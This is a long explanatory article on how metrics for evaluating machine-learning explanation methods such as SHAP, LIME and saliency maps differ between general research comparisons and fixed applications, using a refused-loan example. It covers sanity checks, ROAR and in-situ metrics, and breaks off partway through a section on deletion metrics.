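# How the choice of metric for AI explanations differs between researchers and practitioners

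## Two questions an evaluation of explanations can answer

Explainable artificial intelligence is research on making the outputs of complex machine learning models understandable to people. A deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has so many learned parameters that nobody can tell from them why it produced a particular output. An explanation method takes a model and one of its outputs and produces an explanation, such as a list of influential features, a comparable past case, a short rule or a sentence of text. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case, while SHAP divides the output among the input features using a rule from game theory. The two can give different explanations of the same output. Researchers have proposed hundreds of metrics for judging which explanations are better. Some are suited to finding out whether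 a method works in general, and others to finding out whether it works for one model and one use.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.60. The model estimates 0.45 for an applicant with heavy debts, two missed payments and an income slightly above average. In the United States, the lender must then send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

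A common way to find them is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. In the survey of users in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 55.8% of respondents had used it. The numbers always depend on a comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that in the family of methods that includes SHAP, the user picks a reference case, and the method takes the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for the reference, then divides that difference among the features. If the reference is a typical applicant, for whom the model's output is 0.80, the amount to divide is 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35.

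The method swaps the refused applicant's values into the typical applicant's file, in every combination. Debt alone lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.70. Missed payments alone lower it to 0.65. Both together lower it to 0.40, which is more than the two separate drops added up, and income adds 0.05 whatever else is in the file. How much of the drop belongs to debt therefore depends on the order of the swaps: 0.10 if debt goes in first, 0.25 if it goes in after the missed payments. SHAP averages over all orders. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, give the formula for the contribution of feature $i$ among $M$ features, which in slightly simplified notation is

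$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. For this applicant the formula gives −0.175 for debt, −0.225 for missed payments and +0.05 for income, which add up to −0.35. The letter would name missed payments first and debt second. (With 50 features there are about a thousand trillion combinations, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP work with approximations.)

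If the reference is instead an applicant who has also missed two payments but is otherwise typical, the model's output for the reference is 0.65. Missed payments now contribute nothing, because both applicants missed two, and debt contributes −0.25. Both calculations are correct, but the main reason for the refusal has changed even though the model and the applicant have not.

### Properties and metrics

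Whether either list is a good explanation depends on what someone wants from an explanation. A property is a quality that an explanation should have, and a metric is a procedure for measuring that property as a number. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between the criterion an evaluator cares about and the way to measure it.

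Four properties come up often in evaluations of explanations. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people expect. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a letter that gives missed payments as the reason for a refusal will look sensible to most loan officers even if the model relied on the applicant's postcode. Stability is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs, so that two nearly identical applicants do not receive different reasons. Compactness is how little the reader has to take in, so a letter with three reasons is more compact than one with forty.

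An explanation cannot always have all of these properties at once. If the model's behaviour differs sharply between two nearly identical applicants, a faithful explanation has to differ too, which makes it less stable. Priorities also vary with the usage context, meaning what someone needs the explanation for. In an example from Liao and colleagues, an engineer debugging a model needs faithful explanations, while a layperson taking advice from a model may accept a less faithful explanation that is more compact.

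One property can have many metrics. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), most metrics for the faithfulness of a feature attribution change the features that the explanation marks as important, usually by setting them to reference values, and check whether the model's output moves. The way the features are changed can reverse which explanation looks better. Suppose that the lender's file holds the missed payments twice, once from each of two credit bureaus. The model's score for refusal is 0.9 when the file contains the debts and at least one bureau's record, 0.8 with bureau records alone, and 0.3 with the debts alone. One explanation names only the first bureau's record, and another names only the debts. If the evaluator keeps just the named feature, the score falls by 0.1 for the bureau record and by 0.6 for the debts, so the bureau record looks like the better explanation.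 If the evaluator instead deletes the named feature, the score doesn't move for the bureau record, because the other bureau's copy remains, but it falls by 0.1 for the debts, so the debts look better.

These two metrics are called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree in this way with a third faithfulness metric, infidelity. They attribute the reversals to choices that the definition of faithfulness leaves open, so more careful measurement would not remove the reversals. A claim that a method "is faithful" is therefore incomplete without the name of the metric.

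### Three levels of evaluation

None of the metrics so far requires anyone to read the explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how much they involve people and real work, and this is still the usual scheme.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The evaluator picks a formal quantity, such as the number of features in the explanation, and uses it as a proxy metric, meaning a substitute for the outcome that matters, chosen because it is easier to obtain. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the type of model, and possibly also where a method was immature or a human experiment would be unethical. The approach has spread well beyond those cases. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and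 Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes it as the dominant one in the literature.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. The participants can be laypeople, which makes the study cheaper. Stefanowski reports a study of this kind by Zofia Frackowiak, in which 148 people compared explanations of an image classifier's outputs for well-known animals and chose up to two as the best for each picture. The explanations came from three methods that highlight parts of the picture. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. But ACE came first for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant, and respondents without experience of explanation methods preferred it to ProtoPNet. This kind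 of vote measures preference, and a different task would be needed to test whether the respondents understood the classifier any better.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, loan officers would use the explanations to decide actual applications, and the evaluator would count the errors they caught or check whether their decisions became less discriminatory. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task. Application-grounded evaluation is the most expensive level and the only one that measures the intended outcome directly.

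They recommend choosing the level of evaluation that matches the claim. Someone who claims that a method helps in a particular application should provide evidence from that application, or at least from a human experiment on a closely related task. Functionally-grounded metrics are enough to support a claim that a method optimises some formal definition of interpretability.

### An average and a single value

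The level of an evaluation doesn't determine how widely its result should apply. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, where each cell records how well the method served the task. This matrix gives a simple notation for the difference between the researcher's question and the practitioner's.

Write $c = (f, D, t, u)$ for a setting, made up of a model $f$, a dataset $D$, a task $t$ and a group of users $u$. Write $q(m, c)$ for the score of explanation method $m$ in that setting, on some metric where higher is better. A general comparison is after the method's average over the whole range of settings in which people might use it, and estimates that average from the $n$ settings that the researcher has tested:

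$$\hat{Q}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(m, c_i)$$

A lender choosing for a fixed application needs one value, $q(m, c_0)$, where $c_0$ consists of the lender's own model and applicants, the decision at hand and the officers who make it.

The method with the best average may not be the best in a particular setting. Suppose method A scores 0.8 in four settings and 0.3 in a fifth, while method B scores 0.6 in all five. A's average is 0.70 and B's is 0.60, so a researcher is right to rank A first, but a practitioner working in the fifth setting should still use B. Testing more models and datasets makes $\hat{Q}(m)$ more precise but does little to help estimate $q(m, c_0)$, which requires data from more of this lender's applicants and loan officers. The average also depends on which settings are included, so averaging over fifty image classifiers could well produce a different winner than averaging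 over fifty credit models.

Functionally-grounded metrics do not include the task $t$ or the users $u$, because nobody uses the explanation during the evaluation. The task and the users can affect the result only through the evaluator's choice of metric, which is easy to overlook when the score looks precise.

Stating $t$ precisely also takes some work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that researchers optimise narrow technical objectives but claim broad uses for their methods, such as "debugging" or "trust". They propose that researchers and users narrow the use down together before anyone picks a method. In their example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs, a goal too broad to test. Questioning reveals a more specific worry, that the model reports a tennis racket because it has detected a person. An evaluator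 can test whether an explanation method exposes that fault.

A claim about how stable explanations are also needs to specify both $m$ and $f$. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three neural networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's explanations shifted during the last phase of training. (Stability usually refers to changes in the input, not the model.) They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after that phase, and scored the overlap between the highlighted regions from 0 to 1. InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 with the explanation method LayerCAM (0.777 to 0.699), but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 to 0.690). The third network, ResNet50V2, scored lowest with both methods, so only the top two places switched. The evidence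 covers only two methods and one medical task, but it is enough to show that stability doesn't depend on the network alone.

### Five levels of dependence on model and data

Metrics differ in how much of the setting they leave unchanged. The most thorough account of this is *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of functionally-grounded evaluation. The reviewers first searched three databases, mainly for existing surveys, and then followed the references back to the publications that had introduced each metric. Of 1,459 papers, they read 866 in full and kept 362, each of which proposed a metric or a variant of one. They merged the more than 400 metrics from these papers, many of them near-duplicates, into 41 groups.

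They sorted the groups in three ways. The first is by the type of explanation each group applies to. The second is by seven properties, which are faithfulness, plausibility, stability and compactness (some under different names), coverage (whether the method produces an explanation for every case), consistency (whether it produces the same explanation when run again on the same case) and efficiency. The third, which bears most directly on the two questions, has five levels based on how strongly a metric depends on the model and data or interferes with them.

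| Level | What the metric needs | Groups | An example with the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The explanation and the input | 13 | Count the reasons in the letter |
| II | Also the model's outputs or internal activations | 13 | Explain the same refusal twice and compare |
| III | Altered inputs | 7 | Set the named features to reference values and record the new output |
| IV | An altered model | 6 | Retrain the model without the named features |
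| V | Specially built data or models | 2 | Invent applicants whose outcome depends on debt alone, and check that the explanation names debt |

Levels I to III are in situ, meaning that the evaluator computes the metric on the model in use without changing it. Levels IV and V are ex situ because they need an altered model or a specially built dataset or model. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the shift from in situ to ex situ as gradual.

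Level V has only two groups, but one of them, comparison with a dataset that supplies the right answer, draws on 119 publications, more than any other group in the review. The median group draws on five. These figures count proposals of metrics and are little evidence of how often anyone uses them. The properties are also spread unevenly across the levels. Metrics for compactness and plausibility are almost all at Levels I and II. Every metric for stability requires changing the input or the model, and metrics for faithfulness exist at all five levels. A practitioner who stays in situ can still find at least one metric for each of the seven properties.

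Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that metrics from the higher levels typically interest researchers who want to judge a method in general more than practitioners with a fixed application. For these practitioners, such metrics are "usually less suitable", especially those at Level V. For example, a lender that retrains its model for a Level IV metric obtains $q(m, c')$, where $c'$ contains a model that it will never use. The score may be a fair or poor guide to $q(m, c_0)$, and the lender can't tell which from the metric alone. For a researcher, though, an altered or artificial model is another setting to learn from, and an artificial one has the advantage of a known right answer.

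The reviewers base this argument on what the metrics require. They classified metrics but ran no experiments with them, so they did not test whether ex-situ scores mislead practitioners or how often. Elsewhere in the review they make the stronger claim that only in-situ metrics inform the quality of explanations in their deployment context. The version with "usually" is easier to defend, as a case from climate science shows.

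### The question and the job title

The two questions are called the researcher's and the practitioner's for convenience, but a person's role doesn't reliably predict which one they are asking. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier schemes that derived people's needs from their role or their expertise. Many needs cut across both. An auditor may want the same feature-level detail as the engineer who built the model. Doctors and patients, whom some schemes group together as "consumers" of a model, are likely to need different explanations of the same output.

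In *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), the academic scientists Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues asked the practitioner's question, which explanation method to trust for a given task. Their task was to predict the decade from a map of the year's temperatures, and they had two neural networks that did this. They scored a range of explanation methods on five properties against a random explanation. Faithfulness scores followed a similar pattern for both networks, but stability and compactness scores depended on the network. Even for one network, the scores depended on the metric. One faithfulness metric gave every method a positive score, while another gave negative scores to the methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. For the simpler network, they chose LRP-z, which passes the output backwards through the layers to the input, and used it to examine how much the network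 relied on the North Atlantic.

One property they wanted for this choice was that explanations change when the network's parameters are scrambled. The test for this is a Level IV metric, which they call crucial for networks whose parameters have a physical meaning. Here an ex-situ metric was useful for a fixed application, partly because the altered models were scrambled copies of the network under study. A benchmark built around an unrelated model would have been less informative.

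Amazon's engineers were in the opposite position. Clarify, the tool that Hardt and colleagues describe, explains the outputs of whatever models Amazon's cloud customers have trained. One design requirement was that it work across many industries, kinds of model, and uses such as fraud detection and credit risk. The team chose KernelSHAP because it performs well and doesn't need access to a model's internals. Although Clarify is a commercial product, its builders needed $\hat{Q}(m)$, with their customers as the settings. A bank that adopts Clarify gets a method chosen for Amazon's customers in general, so it still has to find out how well KernelSHAP explains its own credit model to its own loan officers.

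## Metrics that need an altered model or a known right answer

A bank cannot check KernelSHAP's explanations of its credit model against the correct ones, because nobody knows what those are. With ex-situ metrics, the evaluator either builds a model or dataset with a known right answer, or alters the model so heavily that a faithful explanation should change and checks whether it does. Researchers have used both approaches to decide which explanation methods to trust, and later work has overturned some of the early conclusions.

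### A model that anyone can read

The easiest model to read is a linear one. Take

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

with three input features, the third of which the model ignores. At the input (1, 2, 5) the output is 5. Compared with a baseline of all zeros, the first feature contributes 3, the second 2 and the third nothing, which adds up to the output. SHAP gives exactly these numbers. So does integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled. The gradient itself, which is how much the output changes per unit of each feature, is 3, 1 and 0.

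Both lists are correct, so the "right answer" depends on what the explanation should report. An explanation that gave weight to the third feature would be wrong either way, even though that feature has the largest input, 5. The two lists rank the features in the same order here, but not at the input (1, 4, 5). There the contributions become 3, 4 and 0, which puts the second feature first, while the gradient stays at 3, 1 and 0.

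*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows how this can make a metric unfair. A common faithfulness metric measures how fast the output falls as features are deleted in order of their stated importance. At (1, 4, 5), deleting the second feature lowers the output by 4 and deleting the first lowers it by 3, so the gradient scores worse than the contributions. Yet the gradient is meant to show only the model's sensitivity, and it does so perfectly. Wang and Wang conclude that a metric can reasonably evaluate an explanation only if the two have compatible goals.

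Evaluators can also write a classifier as a set of explicit rules, so that they know which features decide each case. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that this works only for explanation methods that need nothing but the classifier's inputs and outputs. Methods that pass signals back through a neural network can't be tested this way, because a set of rules contains no network. Linear models are also limited as tests, because they contain none of the interactions between features that make a deep network hard to explain. Failure on a linear model reveals a serious problem with a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a deep network.

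### Data built around a known answer

An evaluator can get closer to realistic models by training an ordinary model on invented data, such as the applicants whose outcome depends on debt alone. The evaluator then compares each explanation with the features that determine the outcome. A close match suggests that the method finds the features that matter. However, the known answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. If the invented applicants with heavy debts also tend to have low incomes, the model may rely partly on income. A faithful explanation would then include income, and the evaluator would mark it wrong.

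Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by taking the right answer from the trained model. They build on FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues of computer-drawn birds, in which the combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail determines the class. To find the true importance of a part $S_j$ in a picture $x$, the evaluator removes the part, fills the gap with the background behind it, and records how far the model's output falls:

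$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Cutting a wing out of a natural photograph would leave a picture unlike anything the model had seen, and the output might change for that reason alone. FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so the model has already seen such images. Because $g_j$ comes from the model's own behaviour, it is valid even for a model that classifies badly.

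Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to silhouettes of the birds, to time series that trace the birds' outlines, and to tables of numbers. They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. For seven of them, the table below gives the average similarity between the explanation and the true importance, where 1 is a perfect match. (DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, RISE covers random parts of the input, and LORE learns rules around the case.)

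| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. The methods' ranking also depends on how the evaluator compares an explanation with the truth. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes, but it came first (0.93) on a second measure, which checks whether an explanation separates relevant areas from irrelevant ones. The gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance. LIME first divides the picture into segments, which helps it find the bird but not the part of the bird that decided the class.

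The gradient scored almost perfectly on tables, but at least part of its lead over integrated gradients probably comes from how the evaluators defined each feature's true importance. Features there move in steps of 0.01, and the evaluators measured how far the output falls when a feature drops by one step. In the linear example, one step lowers the output by 0.03, 0.01 and 0, which is the gradient multiplied by 0.01. If the evaluator scales each list to add up to 1 and sums the smaller of the two values for each feature, the gradient scores 1.00. The contributions 3, 2 and 0 score only 0.85, although they are exactly right about the comparison with zero. The resulting ranking is useful to someone who cares about small changes, but a lender that has to explain a refusal relative to a typical applicant needs a different definition of true importance.

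Removing one part at a time also misses the importance of duplicated information. In the loan file with duplicate records from two credit bureaus, each record would get a "true" importance of zero because the other remains.

### Right answers drawn by people

In some datasets, people have marked the right answers by hand, for example by drawing a box around the dog in a photograph labelled "dog". The Pointing Game, a popular metric that uses these annotations, counts an explanation as a hit if its highest-rated pixel falls inside the box. The evaluator doesn't need an altered model, but someone has to annotate the data.

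Wang and Wang tested the Pointing Game on a case with a known answer. They trained a sparse linear model to recognise handwritten digits and explained it by multiplying each pixel by its weight, which is exactly how the model computes its scores. The explanations scored 100%. They then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it raised the score of every digit by the same amount, which left the classifications unchanged and the accuracy at 79.51%. But the largest contribution now came from a corner that no annotator would mark, so the Pointing Game score dropped to 0%, even though the explanations were as faithful as before.

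A person draws a box around what people would look at, without consulting the model, so an explanation's agreement with the box measures plausibility. Wang and Wang note that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, would also score well. Dembinsky and colleagues add that when an explanation falls outside the box, an observer can't tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model is relying on the wrong thing. Engineers are often looking for the second problem, but explanations that reveal it score poorly on this metric.

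Annotations can serve as evidence of faithfulness if there is a separate reason to believe that the model uses what people marked. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed a task that provides such a reason. They put two small photographs side by side, one from a first group of classes (espresso, banana) and one from a second (baboon, payphone), and labelled each pair by the photograph from the first group. A network can do well only by using that photograph and ignoring the other. Their network was about 77% accurate.

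### Randomizing the parameters

The second approach alters the model and needs no known right answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known tests of this kind. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map. In the parameter randomization test, the evaluator copies a trained network, replaces some or all of the copy's learned parameters with random numbers, generates explanations for both networks on the same inputs, and measures how similar the explanations are. Low similarity is good, because if the explanations hardly change, the method is not describing what the network learned.

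Replacing the linear model's weights of 3, 1 and 0 with random ones, such as −1, 2 and 1, changes the gradient, so the gradient passes. A method that returned the input values would give 1, 2 and 5 for both sets of weights and fail.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a large image classifier, Inception v3, and on smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothing. They randomized the layers one at a time, and also cumulatively from the output to the input. The gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed much the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method that fails the test cannot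 support tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging.

In the label randomization test, the evaluator shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a second network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it could only guess on new images. If a method gives the same explanation for a network trained on real diagnoses and one trained on random diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. The explanations from the gradient and GradCAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backpropagation changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant, and an analyst could easily have thought them sensible. One weakness is that two training runs produce different networks even with correct labels, so some change in the explanations is to be expected. The evaluator could measure that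 change by training a third network on the real labels.

### What passing and failing show

The first objection concerned the sign of the scores. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an early version of the results, had found that networks with random parameters produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in *A Note about* (2018) that the comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class, and that integrated gradients passes the test when the signs are kept. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs. With signs, the rank correlation for integrated gradients falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random, although the bird in the picture remains visible to the eye.

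The bird remains because the method multiplies by the input. With the random weights above, the inputs (1, 2, 5) give contributions of −1, 4 and 5, whose absolute values rise in the same order as the inputs. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that this multiplication carries the input's patterns into the explanation. They also found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text.

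Yona and Greenfeld argued that a method can fail the test because of the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a faithful method would give similar maps for both. They therefore ran the test on their paired photographs. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Their evidence consists mostly of example maps, but it shows that the original failure doesn't hold for every task. They accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose maps don't depend on that model, but they worry that a carefully run test may be so easy that it can't distinguish between the methods in use. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already shown that existing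 methods could pass if they were modified slightly to compare the scores for all the labels instead of using only the chosen one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction. Guided Backpropagation did badly on parameter randomization, but it clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on a faithfulness metric that blurs the regions an explanation marks as important and records how far the output falls. They traced the contradiction to two faults in the randomization test. The first is in the usual measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, which contains the factor

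$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the noise alone improves their score.

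The second fault is that randomizing from the output end leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful explanation gives the lake no importance before or after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should also stay much the same. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes the explanation, and never to rank methods that pass.

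Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the explanations over 50 slightly noisy copies of each input before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. The other drops the comparison of maps. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much the explanation's complexity $\xi$ rises, using the entropy of its scores:

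$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the explanation of the trained network and $\hat{e}$ that of the random one. A faithful explanation should become more disordered when the network is randomized, which gives a positive value. Pure noise is equally disordered for both networks, so it scores about zero. With this version of the test, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods that had beaten it in 2018. The repaired test is still not fully reliable, because in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages the explanations of noisy copies) and a version of LRP ranked slightly below random scores.

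Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods and counted all of them as passing because their explanations changed to some degree under randomization. This standard is lenient, and researchers have not agreed on how much change is enough. The disputes undermine the original verdict on Guided Backpropagation and any ranking based on the size of the change, but not the basic idea that an explanation of a model should depend on the model.

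### Removing features and retraining

Faithfulness metrics that delete features test a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, which can itself lower accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they retrained the network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%, so most of the drop had come from the unfamiliarity of the altered photographs.

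Their metric, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), includes the retraining. The evaluator explains every training and test image, replaces the pixels that the explanation ranks highest (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in turn), trains new networks on each altered dataset, and records their accuracy on the altered test images. A steep fall in accuracy is good because it means the explanation method found pixels the network needed. Random rankings and an edge filter serve as controls. On artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, ROAR correctly gave the worst possible ranking a poor result, because accuracy did not fall until the 12 useless features were gone. Without retraining, the same ranking looked quite good.

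Surprisingly, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random on three image datasets. Removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced the new networks' performance less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random on every dataset: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

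Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the method explained, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose that in the data behind the linear example, $x_3$ always equals $5x_1$, as it does at (1, 2, 5). The model $3x_1 + x_2$ ignores $x_3$, and an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first is right. But if the evaluator removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model can learn $0.6x_3 + x_2$ and produce the same outputs. ROAR then records no loss, as if $x_1$ were unimportant. Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed features mattered to the original model, and that measuring at several levels of removal can reveal redundant features, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy is removed. The first point is reasonable, but it doesn't help a method whose correct explanation produced no fall. *GANMEX* (2020)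 describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features than a test of a particular model.

ROAR also favours smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), GradCAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method. The difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps, probably because a network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but can't fill in a whole missing region. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so the improvement reflects a bias in the metric. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds the same preference for blurry maps in both ROAR and a later variant, ROAD. Removing the pixels that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared rank highest tends to remove whole objects, which may partly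 explain these methods' success.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets, including some for a variant that keeps the important pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) made a smaller comparison of eight methods at five levels, with three runs each. Even these 120 runs were too many for the researchers to use ImageNet.

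### What carries over to a fixed application

Researchers can use the scrambled network and the cartoon birds for a general comparison even though nobody will ever use either in practice, and they can repeat the same test on as many models as the budget allows. Invented data also let them change one thing at a time and see which methods fail as a result. For example, they can vary how strongly two features overlap, whereas the overlaps in a lender's historical data are fixed.

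Practitioners can use these tests mainly to rule out explanation methods. A lender that owns its model's weights can copy the model, randomize every layer of the copy, and use the method to generate reasons for the same hundred refused applicants from both versions. This test needs no new labels or training, and Hedström and colleagues have included their versions of it in Quantus, a public software library. If the reasons are the same for both versions, the lender should not use the method to tell applicants why the model refused them. Before rejecting the method, though, the lender should check that the copy's outputs changed and that the comparison kept the signs of the attribution scores. It should also run the test on a random explanation as a control.

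The lender learns much less from a pass than from a failure. KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs, so it will almost certainly pass once randomization has scrambled them, even if its approximations are poor. The test is more useful for methods that use a network's internals. A lender that rents its model from a vendor and has no access to the weights can't run the test.

Known answers can also help practitioners if the test tasks are close to their application. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using partly artificial tasks to compare methods for one task at a time. A lender could keep its real applicants, replace their repayment outcomes with ones that follow a chosen rule, train a copy of its usual kind of model, and see which method recovers the rule. The linear model is useful for checking the software. With a baseline of zeros, KernelSHAP should return 3, 2 and 0 at the input (1, 2, 5). If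 it returns anything else, there is a mistake in the code or the settings.

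## Metrics that run on the deployed model

A lender that rents its credit model from a vendor can't scramble the model's weights or retrain it, but it can still use in-situ metrics, which run on the deployed model. Some of these need only the explanation, and others also need the model's outputs for real applicants. The usual metrics for faithfulness and stability need its outputs for altered copies of applicants' files. The lender can use all of these metrics if the vendor's interface returns a score for any file the lender submits.

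### Size, repeatability and running time

The simplest metric for compactness counts the features whose weight in the explanation exceeds some cut-off. Two others need no cut-off. Let $a_i$ be the absolute weight of feature $i$ among $M$ features, and $p_i$ its share of the total. The entropy and the Gini index are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |a_i - a_j|}{2M \sum_i a_i}$$

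Entropy is zero when one feature has all the weight and highest when every feature has the same weight. The Gini index is 0 when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one feature has all the weight. The refused applicant's SHAP values of −0.175, −0.225 and +0.05 give an entropy of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features, and a Gini index of 0.26.

Neither calculation uses the model. An explanation that attributed the refusal entirely to income would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score, even though income counted in the applicant's favour.

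Repeatability, which Dembinsky and colleagues call consistency, is an issue for methods that sample at random, such as LIME and KernelSHAP. The evaluator explains the same case $R$ times and averages the similarity between every pair of results:

$$C = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<s} \text{sim}(e_r, e_s)$$

Suppose the lender explains one refusal five times and scores each pair of runs 1 if they give the same top two reasons in the same order, and 0 otherwise. If four runs agree and the fifth swaps the reasons, six of the ten pairs match and $C$ is 0.6. Taking more samples usually improves repeatability, and an evaluator can increase the number of samples until the explanations stop changing. Each explanation then takes longer, and the lender can measure this in seconds per explanation on its own hardware. A method that returned the same list for every applicant would score perfectly on repeatability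 and very well on speed.

### Deletion and insertion

The most popular faithfulness metrics for feature attributions come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. For deletion, the evaluator removes features from the input in order of their stated importance and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation has found the features that the model relies on, the output should fall quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. With $p_k$ as the output after $k$ of the $n$ features have gone,

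$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

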